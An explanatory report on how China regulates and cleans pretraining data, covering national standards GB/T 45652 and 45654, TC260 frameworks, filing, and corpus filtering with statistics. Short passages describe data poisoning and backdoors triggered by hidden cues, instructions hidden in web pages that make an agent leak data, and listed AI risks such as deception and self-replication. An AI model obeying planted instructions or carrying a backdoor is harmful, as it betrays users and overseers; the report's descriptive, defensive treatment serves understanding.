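# Safety of training data and pretraining in China: rules, methods and research

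## What pretraining is and why its safety matters to Chinese regulators and laboratories

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The model predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time, across a corpus (its collection of training documents) of trillions of words. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and ways of arguing, along with some unwanted material. Chinese regulators worry most about politically forbidden content. Chinese researchers, and increasingly officials, also worry about knowledge of weapons and data planted by attackers. Since 1 November 2025, a recommended national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, has covered the data used in pretraining and later training.

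### From web page to chatbot

Developers start by collecting text. Much of it comes from the open web, where programs called crawlers follow links and copy what they find. In an invented example, someone on a Chinese gardening forum asks how to get rid of rats. The crawler copies the whole page, including the question, eleven replies, the site's menu, an advert for an online casino and one poster's mobile number.

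Next, software cleans the page by removing the menu, masking the phone number and checking whether the corpus already contains the same thread. A classifier, which is a smaller model, then scores the page for some quality such as obscenity, and developers use a threshold score to keep or discard it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as labour-intensive and notes that developers can also use it to reduce privacy violations and examples of dangerous knowledge. Suppose that cleaning removes the casino advert and keeps the thread.

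In pretraining proper, the model reads "keep the bait out of reach of" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "children", the next word in the thread, a probability of 0.02, the penalty, known as the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of 0.02, about 3.9; at a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, to make "children" a little more likely next time. Repeating this over the whole corpus produces a base model. The thread leaves only a tiny adjustment to weights that every other document also adjusts, and is never stored as a record. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost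 hundreds of millions of US dollars.

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question about rats with another question instead of an answer, as forum pages often do. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that human raters or automatic checks approve. At this stage the model learns to explain where to put rat bait and to refuse to help a user poison a neighbour. The refusal governs how the model uses its knowledge of poisons but does not by itself remove that knowledge.

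### Four problems that enter with the data

The casino advert belongs to what Chinese officials call illegal and unhealthy information (违法不良信息), a category that also includes pornography, incitement and forbidden political material. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists such content first among the data risks. The committee says that false or biased training text disturbs the alignment of a model's values and may lead it to produce illegal output. The volume of training text makes harmful content hard to screen out. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need over 33,000 years to read a trillion words.

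Classifiers screen pretraining data in place of human readers, and at that scale even a small error rate produces many mistakes. In a corpus of a billion documents, of which one in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on both harmful and harmless documents would miss 10,000 harmful ones. It would also remove about ten million harmless ones, roughly ten for every harmful document it catches. A stricter threshold would let through fewer harmful documents but remove more harmless ones.

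Dangerous knowledge is harder to define. It is information that would materially help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Nearly everything in a textbook on pesticides is harmless, but some of the chemistry is relevant to nerve agents. A model can also assemble dangerous knowledge from pages that no censor would object to individually. Deleting everything close to the subject would also remove a good deal of useful material on medicine and agriculture. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that TC260 came close to admitting in the 2025 edition of its framework that modern training inevitably absorbs such dual-use knowledge. TC260 nonetheless proposed excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

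Poisoned data, by contrast, is planted on purpose. China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about it in April 2026. UDN's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, a Taiwanese news report on the warning, says the ministry defines it as malicious data, disguised as normal samples, that an attacker injects into training data to weaken a model or make it less accurate. For example, a pesticide seller might flood gardening forums with invented testimonials. According to the ministry, even a small amount of false content can become a "standard answer" after repeated learning. Ordinary filters miss the fake testimonials because they contain nothing obscene or illegal for a classifier to detect. Ordinary testing also misses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, unless the tester happens to use that trigger.

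A model can also acquire values and dispositions that its developer did not choose. If nine tenths of the corpus on a disputed subject comes from one country or political camp, the model will tend to reproduce that balance. Filters can miss this imbalance because they judge documents one at a time, and no single document is at fault. TC260 also cautions that when synthetic data (text that another AI model wrote or rewrote) enters the training set unscreened over successive rounds, errors and existing biases accumulate and rare information is lost.

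Developers usually discover all four problems late. Small trial models, trained on samples of the corpus, catch some faults cheaply, but they may be too weak to show whether a large model could give usable help with a weapon. After the full training run, the developer can't delete what the model has learned the way it would delete a row from a database. TC260 makes the same point about personal data, which is hidden in the model's parameters and may leak if the model has not "forgotten" it. The developer can retrain the model at roughly the original cost, try to suppress the fault in post-training, or use unlearning, which changes the finished model so that it loses specified knowledge.

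Chinese companies have an extra reason to care about pretraining safety because many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. TC260 notes in its 2026 framework that users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and that nobody can push a repair to every copy. Post-training is therefore the stage of development most exposed to tampering. Every downloaded copy retains the effects of filtering the pretraining data, though a determined user can try to teach the model what the developer left out.

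### What anquan means

The central term in Chinese official texts on these subjects is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. In English, safety mostly concerns accidental harm, while security concerns protection against people who intend harm. In official use, *anquan* also extends to the stability of the political system. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that the word blurs together extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear.

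Official translators also switch between "safety" and "security". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024) promises to defuse "AI safety risks" and, a few lines later, to put equal emphasis on "development and security". The Chinese text of the 2026 edition repeats both phrases, using *anquan* each time. A headline in the state newspaper China Daily (2025) gave the framework's title as "security governance framework".

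The ambiguity has led analysts to disagree about a pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, objected that ten of the seventeen had contributed to national standards in which the list of *anquan* risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". He thought the signatories most likely used the word as the standards do. The standards are strong evidence of what a company must do to launch a product in China, but weaker evidence of what its engineers worry about.

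Foreigners also make the opposite mistake of taking every mention of *anquan* to mean censorship. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded from the surrounding text that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The phrase appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with content from generative AI. The word's meaning therefore has to be judged from the risks listed with it.

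The order of priorities is less disputed. Sheehan and Singer, who are more willing than Colville to see common ground, agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

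### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and of generative AI. It runs the filing system (备案), under which public generative AI services must register before launch. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance. For the 2026 AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, it enlisted research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres, according to the official release notice from Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, co-published the framework's 2025 edition and issues alerts about current threats. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported one alert about instructions hidden in web pages that could make the AI agent OpenClaw leak data.

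The Ministry of State Security, which oversees intelligence and the secret police, treats poisoned data as a possible tool of foreign espionage. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023 under the state economic planner, has the more commercial task of promoting the use of data, including AI datasets, as an economic resource. CAICT, a state think tank under the industry ministry, tests AI products. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an open invitation for companies to register for this year's round.

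Commercial developers choose the data for most of the models people use. The most important here are Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory was already among the country's most prolific publishers of technical safety research in 2024, according to Sheehan. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, builds models and open datasets, and in June 2023 it hosted an early public meeting between Chinese and Western scientists on the risks of advanced AI. University groups, including those at Tsinghua and Peking, produced much of the published safety work at that time, while companies produced rather little.

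Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, publishes *AI Safety in China* and an annual survey of the field. Much English-language writing on the subject relies on these publications. Concordia also tests models and organises safety forums in China, so it takes part in the field it reports on.

### Law, regulation, standard, framework

The rules these bodies issue differ widely in legal force. Laws, which the national legislature passes, rank highest. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply most directly to a training corpus. Breaching the last can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. The same newsletter reports that police penalised a supplier of AI training datasets for processing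 facial data without first assessing the impact on personal information. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) observes that Chinese data protection law rests mainly on consent and demands exhaustive disclosure of how a company processes data. This makes compliance awkward for anyone who trains on web data, since crawlers collect it without asking for consent.

Regulations rank below laws and also bind companies. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) lists three on particular kinds of AI, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative services, with the CAC leading most of this work. National standards rank below regulations. Those with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with GB/T are recommendations that a company may depart from without breaking the law. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard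 for AI agents, but the standard on pretraining data is a GB/T. Frameworks such as TC260's annual document have no legal force.

In practice, the lower-ranking documents matter more than their rank suggests. A generative AI service must pass a safety assessment before it can launch, and Ng explained that in 2024 these assessments largely followed a technical document TC260 had issued that February. A regulator can therefore hold a company to a document that is formally voluntary. Frameworks also guide which standards are written. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

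Some guidance is dropped when a document becomes a national standard. The February 2024 document advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. Ng noted that the first draft of the corresponding national standard, which TC260 published that May, no longer specified those risks. The political content remained, and breaches of core socialist values come first in the finished standard's list.

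## What Chinese standards require of pretraining data

China's detailed rules on pretraining data grew out of a few lines in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China's regulation on chatbots and image generators. The regulation took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers must also take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data, but the article sets no measure of quality.

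The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter, making providers responsible for the legitimacy of all their pretraining data sources. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final text replaced this language with a duty to "employ effective measures". That duty is easier for a company that crawls the web to meet, because it can document its measures but can hardly vouch for the origin of a billion pages.

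Article 2 of the Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore pretrain a model on anything the general data and copyright laws allow, and the Measures apply only once someone turns the model into a public service.

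TC260 supplied the missing detail in February 2024 with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, explains that such documents often prepare for a national standard or stand in until one exists. Two national standards followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The broader one, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, covers a generative AI service as a whole, from training data to complaint handling. The narrower one is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652.

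### Who wrote GB/T 45652, and what they changed

Twenty-eight organisations drafted GB/T 45652. Zhongguancun Laboratory, a Beijing research institute, is listed first, followed by CNCERT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Peking and Tsinghua universities took part, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies include Alibaba, Baidu, Ant, Huawei's cloud business, Xiaomi and the model developers 01.AI and ModelBest. Many of the firms that must meet the standard therefore helped write it. DeepSeek is not listed, though it helped draft GB/T 45654. Moonshot AI and ByteDance are not listed as drafters of either standard.

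The final standard is considerably stricter than the version released for public consultation. The consultation version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had no limit on the share of bad content in a source, no minimum share for each source, and no clause on domestic data. It required developers to identify risky content and record what they found, but mentioned filtering only as one way to make a model less likely to generate such content. The final version requires them to filter all data before training. It also raises the sample for checking source records from 100 items to 1,000 for each type of source.

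The consultation draft of GB/T 45652 had its own list of risks and an annex requiring a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The final version refers readers to GB/T 45654 for the risks, and the keyword figures are now in an advisory annex to that standard. English-language descriptions of GB/T 45652 are often based on the draft. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation of the draft in November 2025, it had not found a public full text of the final version.

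### The 29 risks

Almost every threshold in GB/T 45652 depends on what counts as "illegal and unhealthy information". The standard defines this term as information that contains any of 29 risks, which GB/T 45654 sets out in four groups.

| Group | Risks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
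| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |

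Developers outside China share most of these concerns. CSET's translators single out bias, the disclosure of personal data and copyright infringement as internationally recognised risks. Developers abroad also commonly filter out terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and pornography. The distinctly political entries are the first three in group A.1. They cover much more than incitement to violence, since an accurate report of a mining disaster could arguably harm the national image. "False and harmful information" falls between the shared concerns and the political ones, because what it covers depends on who decides what is false. The list does not include dangerous knowledge about weapons.

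Some entries make little sense as properties of a document because the standards turn rules about how companies should behave into labels for training data. Unlike a trade secret, the use of a platform to create a monopoly is hardly something a web page can contain. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's text, forbids providers to use algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition, and it lists the same eight grounds of discrimination as the standards, in the same order.

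Copyright is a more practical problem, because if every article copied without permission counts as an infringement, a large share of any web crawl is unclean and no such corpus could meet the thresholds described below. GB/T 45652 also has a separate clause on intellectual property, which requires developers to identify the "main" infringement risks and leave out data in which they find a problem. That suggests a looser test in practice, but the standard does not specify how a person checking a sample should label an ordinary newspaper article.

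The keyword rules give a better idea of the priorities. The advisory annex to GB/T 45654 calls for at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in A.1 and at least 100 for each of the nine in A.2, with weekly updates. It sets no minimum for commercial violations or personal rights. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, infers from this that political content is the main concern. The minimums also cover discrimination, which weakens that inference a little. Keywords are also poor at detecting copyright infringement or defamation, which may partly explain why the drafters set no minimum for those groups.

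### Collecting the data

Under GB/T 45652, a developer must assess a source before collecting data from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. Suppose the gardening forum from the previous section has 100,000 pages. If 4,000 are bad, the developer can collect the forum and filter those pages out later, but if 6,000 are bad, it may not collect any of them, including the 94,000 harmless pages.

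Neither national standard sets the number of pages a developer must read to estimate that share, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 7 per cent of the forum's pages are bad and someone checks 100 at random, there is about a 29 per cent chance that they find five or fewer bad pages and the forum passes. An assessor later reviews at least 10 per cent of the developer's assessment records. This shows whether the developer followed its own procedure, but it does not make the original estimate more accurate.

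Developers must also record the source of all their data. They must keep the web address for a website, the name, supplier and a valid contract or licence for a purchased dataset, and a record of users' authorisation for text they typed into a chatbot. Developers may not collect data that others have clearly marked as off limits. GB/T 45654 gives the example of a site that uses the robots exclusion protocol, which uses a file to list the pages crawlers should not visit.

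Each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language, needs several sources, and each source must supply at least 1 per cent of that type. The minimum presumably stops a developer from adding a token second source to a corpus that comes almost entirely from one place. Read literally, though, it limits each type to 100 sources, and a crawl of the Chinese web covers far more sites than that.

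The effect of both limits depends on how a developer counts sources. GB/T 45654 defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset "or the like". If a developer treats an entire open web crawl as one source, it can easily meet the 1 per cent minimum. But the 5 per cent limit then applies to the average of the whole crawl, so a site full of prohibited material can be included among millions of harmless ones. If the developer counts each domain separately, the 5 per cent limit can screen out such sites, but the 1 per cent minimum becomes impossible to meet. The assessment method in GB/T 45652 seems to take account of this difficulty, since it places the check on minimum shares under open-source datasets.

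### Filtering and mixing

Before training, developers must filter all their data to remove illegal and unhealthy information. GB/T 45652 lists keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as possible methods and lets developers choose. For text, however, it requires a library of sensitive keywords, a second library for ambiguous expressions and a classifier that recognises private or sensitive information. Images, audio and video each need their own filters.

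Developers must also assess each language separately, with its own keyword library and classifier. A Chinese keyword list doesn't work on Arabic text, and a literal translation of the list would miss slang and euphemisms. When developers translate training text, they must check that its meaning remains safe in the new language. Adapting the filters to each language's grammar and context is recommended but not required.

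The standard distinguishes throughout between requirements (应, "shall") and recommendations (宜, "should"). To use the mobile number in the gardening thread, the developer must have the owner's consent or another legal ground, but masking the number is only recommended. Checking for poisoned data and appointing a dedicated data security team are also only recommended, while backups, encryption in transit and a regular security assessment are required.

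Every item also carries a label with its origin, and developers must keep training batches separate and identifiable. If a website later turns out to have been hacked, the developer can find which documents came from it and which batches contained them, then leave those documents out of the next training run.

A developer that uses foreign data must include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same training batch. The standard gives no figure, and the assessor checks only that a record of a reasonable mix exists. The Chinese term for "foreign" (境外) means outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. CSET's summary of an early version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), describes the draft as requiring more foreign-language content. By February 2024 the wording began with "if it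 is necessary to use foreign corpora", which makes foreign text sound more like an exception.

The rules are stricter for post-training data. After filtering, fine-tuning data must contain no known risky content, and developers must record the provider, version and date of any text that another AI model wrote. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so people can check a far larger share of them.

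### The acceptance test

Once the corpus is ready for training, it must pass two checks. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be free of risky content. Software then examines at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be free of risky content. Both pass rates date back to TC260's technical document of February 2024.

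A manual sample of 4,000 items passes if no more than 160 are bad. At that rate of 4 per cent, a corpus of a billion documents would contain 40 million bad ones. The share of text that is bad could be higher or lower than 4 per cent, because the standard does not define the size of an item. A one-line forum reply and a 300-page book may each count as one.

Random sampling adds a little uncertainty. If the true rate is *p* and the sample has *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.04 and *n* at 4,000, this is about 0.3 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such samples would show a rate between 3.4 and 4.6 per cent. This range is almost the same for a corpus of a million documents as for one of a billion.

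Whether a corpus close to the limit passes depends partly on chance. At a true rate of 4 per cent, it passes about half the time. At 3.5 per cent it passes about 96 times in 100, and at 4.6 per cent only about 4 times in 100. These odds assume a single sample, but GB/T 45652 has no rule against drawing another after a failure. A corpus with a true rate of 4.3 per cent has nearly a one in five chance of passing on each attempt, and a more than 60 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

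The manual check is poor at finding rare material. If one document in 100,000 contained something especially harmful, a billion documents would include 10,000 of these, but a sample of 4,000 would miss them all about 96 per cent of the time. The test also gives each item the same weight, so a crude insult about someone's home province counts as much against a developer as a terrorist training manual.

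The automatic check covers far more data, at least 100 million documents in a corpus of a billion. Sampling error is therefore negligible, and the main concern is the quality of the software. A developer may filter the corpus with a classifier and then test it with the same one. The test will then find almost nothing, even if bad documents remain, because the classifier has already removed everything it recognises as bad. An independent classifier would be more informative but could also fail good data. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless documents, it would use up half the allowance on a clean corpus. People reading the 4,000 items are therefore the main check on what the software misses.

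Of the two national standards, GB/T 45652 calls for a sample of 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, while GB/T 45654 calls for 4,000 from each medium. The second method is better for mixed corpora. If images made up 1 per cent of the items and half of them were pornographic, they would add only half a percentage point to the combined rate, but a separate sample of images would fail.

The 4 per cent allowance is hard to reconcile with the duty to filter all the data and remove what is illegal or unhealthy. The standard also has a stricter test at the preprocessing stage. An assessor draws at least 1,000 filtered items, and every one must be clean unless the developer has already recorded the bad ones and kept them out of training. A sample of 1,000 from a corpus at the 4 per cent limit would contain about 40 bad items. Even if only one item in 1,000 were bad, a sample that size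 would have only a 37 per cent chance of being clean.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the filtering requirement as a duty to run every item through the filters and act on whatever they flag. The 4 per cent then allows for material that the filters did not recognise. The exception for recorded items in the smaller test fits this reading. Some conflict remains, however, because an assessor who finds an unrecorded bad item among the 1,000 would have to fail a corpus that could comfortably pass the larger test. The 2024 technical document had the same conflict, since it required developers to "thoroughly filter out" all such information but also set the 96 per cent threshold.

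### How filing gives the standards force

The GB/T standards are voluntary, but many companies must still file. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires filing and a safety assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". According to the Library of Congress, the April 2023 draft had required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final wording is narrower, but in practice it still covers ordinary chatbots and image generators.

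*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of the procedure, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is public-facing, the company must then complete a much harder filing. It submits a report on its own safety assessment, its service agreement, its rules for data annotation, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace authority test accounts. Officials, or agencies working for them, question the model before launch, and the company may have to fine-tune it several times until the CAC is satisfied.

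Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese technology regulation, has cited lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan has argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan for public chatbots, since the authorities do not formally reject companies but can keep a product offline indefinitely. A company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again. The government publishes only the successful registrations, which numbered 190 by August 2024. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45 per cent of them registered, but many of the others came from research institutes that may never have wanted to launch a service.

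The assessment report links the standards to filing. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company marks each provision in the report as met, not met or not applicable and attaches evidence. It may use a different safeguard if it proves that the effect is the same. The head of the company, the person responsible for safety and the person responsible for legal compliance all sign the report. GB/T 45654, which builds on that document, lists filing as one of its purposes and refers companies to GB/T 45652 for the details of training data. GB/T 45652 is less closely tied to filing. Its 2024 draft was intended as a reference for regulators' assessments, but the final text mentions only self-assessment and assessment by third parties.

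Developers who build on someone else's model cannot easily carry out the corpus test. A start-up that fine-tunes Meta's Llama, for example, cannot sample 4,000 items from data that Meta never released. TC260's 2024 document avoided this problem by requiring such companies to use a foundation model that had already been filed with regulators. Geopolitechs reported that the first draft of GB/T 45654 dropped this requirement after industry objections. The change let Chinese companies use more models, but it also removed one way for regulators to trace a service back to its underlying data.

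### Enforcement

Regulators appear to check a model's answers much more thoroughly than its training data. They can see the answers through test accounts, but the corpus is not among the attachments that Bit Wise lists, so they largely depend on the company's description of it. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. Hardly any company had hired an outside assessor. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argued that companies could train on prohibited data and hide it.

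NetEase told its customers that provincial offices often expect more than the written minimum. It recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, where the standard required 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of 97 per cent on forbidden questions, where the minimum was 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in making compliance sound difficult. Both examples also concern the finished model, so they aren't evidence that officials are equally strict about the corpus.

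All this evidence dates from 2024, before the national standards took effect, and the procedure was already changing. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the harder process for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost to companies. Under the newer standards, officials could ask to see more, including origin labels and filtering records. In a note on its May 2026 translation of GB/T 45654, CSET still doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

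Some companies would prefer regulators to focus on what models produce. In April 2024 Alibaba argued for a more open approach to training data, apart from three red lines covering national security, personal information and trade secrets. It said regulators should handle the remaining risks mostly by restricting model outputs and providing remedies afterwards. Alibaba has an interest in access to more data, and it helped draft both standards, which took the opposite approach. Its argument works for an online chatbot, whose operator can inspect every answer, but is much weaker for a downloadable model, because the developer cannot control the output once others run it.

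### Training data in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's annual AI Safety Governance Framework addresses the same issues but sets no thresholds or tests. The 2024 edition lists four data risks: unlawful collection, improper or poisoned content, poor annotation and leaks. In response, TC260 calls for truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, with wrong or biased material promptly filtered out. This edition already excluded sensitive weapons data, but neither national standard does.

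The second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 15 September 2025, about six weeks before the two standards took effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, which has more than 30 measures for the stages of development and use. Most of the article's examples apply after pretraining, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version, checking outside tools for weaknesses and watermarking output.

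The third edition, from September 2026, lists seven data risks instead of the earlier four. TC260 now treats unclear origins as a separate risk, which it describes as failing to record training data or to take effective steps to ensure that its sources are lawful. This matches the record-keeping duties in GB/T 45652. The entry on poisoning now also covers the web pages, document libraries and stored memories that a model consults after its release, which a check of the training corpus would miss.

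TC260 also has a separate entry on synthetic data, which warns that errors can accumulate over successive rounds and that someone may be able to recover the sensitive originals from synthetic text. GB/T 45652 does little to address either risk in pretraining. Its specific rules on AI-generated text, including the duty to assess the risk of invented facts, appear only in the chapter on fine-tuning. Developers must filter machine-written documents in a pretraining corpus like any others, but no clause requires them to record which model wrote them.

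## How Chinese research institutes clean web text for open corpora

Research institutes that publish open corpora give the most detailed accounts of how Chinese developers filter training text. Three of them treat safety as a design goal: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### From crawl to corpus

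Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a new copy, or crawl, of more than two billion web pages about once a month. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* that about 45 per cent of Common Crawl is in English and 5 per cent in Chinese. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest description of the cleaning in *WanJuan-CC*, which covers an English corpus from Shanghai. They started with about 68 billion documents from 90 crawls.

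Their software extracts the readable text from each page and identifies its language. Simple rules then discard documents with, for instance, too few letters or no punctuation. This step removed 37.8 per cent of the documents.

Next, the software looks for near-duplicates, since websites copy articles and adverts from one another. It breaks each document into short overlapping sequences and applies 128 hash functions, each of which turns a sequence into a fixed but random-looking number. For each function, it keeps only the document's smallest number. The chance that two documents share a smallest number equals the proportion of their distinct sequences that appear in both, so if 102 of the 128 numbers match, the overlap is about 80 per cent. This step removed 90.2 per cent of the remaining documents, compared with about 50 per cent for RefinedWeb, an English corpus built for the Falcon models.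 It also left much less text for the slower classifiers to process.

Safety filtering comes next. Jin and colleagues blocked about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words. They tried to leave out words that would delete too much harmless text, such as "breast", which appears in cancer advice as well as pornography. They also used two classifiers to find unsafe pages that the lists missed. One was trained on a public collection of labelled comments to recognise toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. The other was trained on pages from known pornographic sites and an equal number of ordinary pages. The lists and classifiers removed 14.3 per cent of the documents that reached this stage.

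The software also masks personal details such as phone and bank account numbers. Two more classifiers then discard about half of the remaining text as adverts or bad writing. People check samples, and if the quality is too low, the team adjusts the filters and tries again. The final corpus is 1.48 per cent of the original volume.

Earlier Chinese corpora used cruder methods. *CLUECorpus2020* (2020) deleted every sentence that contained an entry from a list of "bad words", a method taken from C4, Google's corpus of English web text.

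### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of harmful documents removed, FP (false positives) the number of harmless ones removed, and FN (false negatives) the number of harmful ones missed.

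Suppose 200,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million (0.2 per cent) are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 90 per cent of them (its recall) but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless documents. It therefore removes 180,000 harmful documents and 1,996,000 harmless ones, so only 8.3 per cent of the documents it removes are harmful (its precision). A higher threshold might reduce recall to 60 per cent and the share of harmless documents flagged to 0.1 per cent. The filter would then remove only about 100,000 harmless documents, and precision would rise to 55 per cent, but it would leave 80,000 harmful documents in the corpus instead of 20,000.

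Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If half of the documents were harmful, the same classifier at the low threshold would have a precision of 97.8 per cent. Developers often test classifiers on balanced samples like this because they would otherwise have to read thousands of documents to find enough harmful ones. A classifier can therefore do well on a balanced test but have very poor precision in use.

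In a very dirty source, missed documents are the bigger problem. If 50 million of 100 million documents are harmful, a classifier with 90 per cent recall would miss five million, which would make up about 9 per cent of the filtered corpus. Blocking the worst websites before running the classifier reduces that number.

### WanJuan-CC, ChineseWebText and CCI

The Shanghai laboratory released WanJuan-CC in February 2024. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the Institute of Automation's corpus that November. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) is the 2024 edition of the Beijing Academy's CCI series, and *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its much larger successor from June 2025. The 2024 corpora are older than most models in current use, but developers still build on them.

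| | WanJuan-CC | ChineseWebText 2.0 | CCI4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Chinese | Chinese and English |
| Raw material | About 68 billion documents from Common Crawl | 6.6 TB from existing Chinese corpora | Existing open corpora and data from companies; no raw total given |
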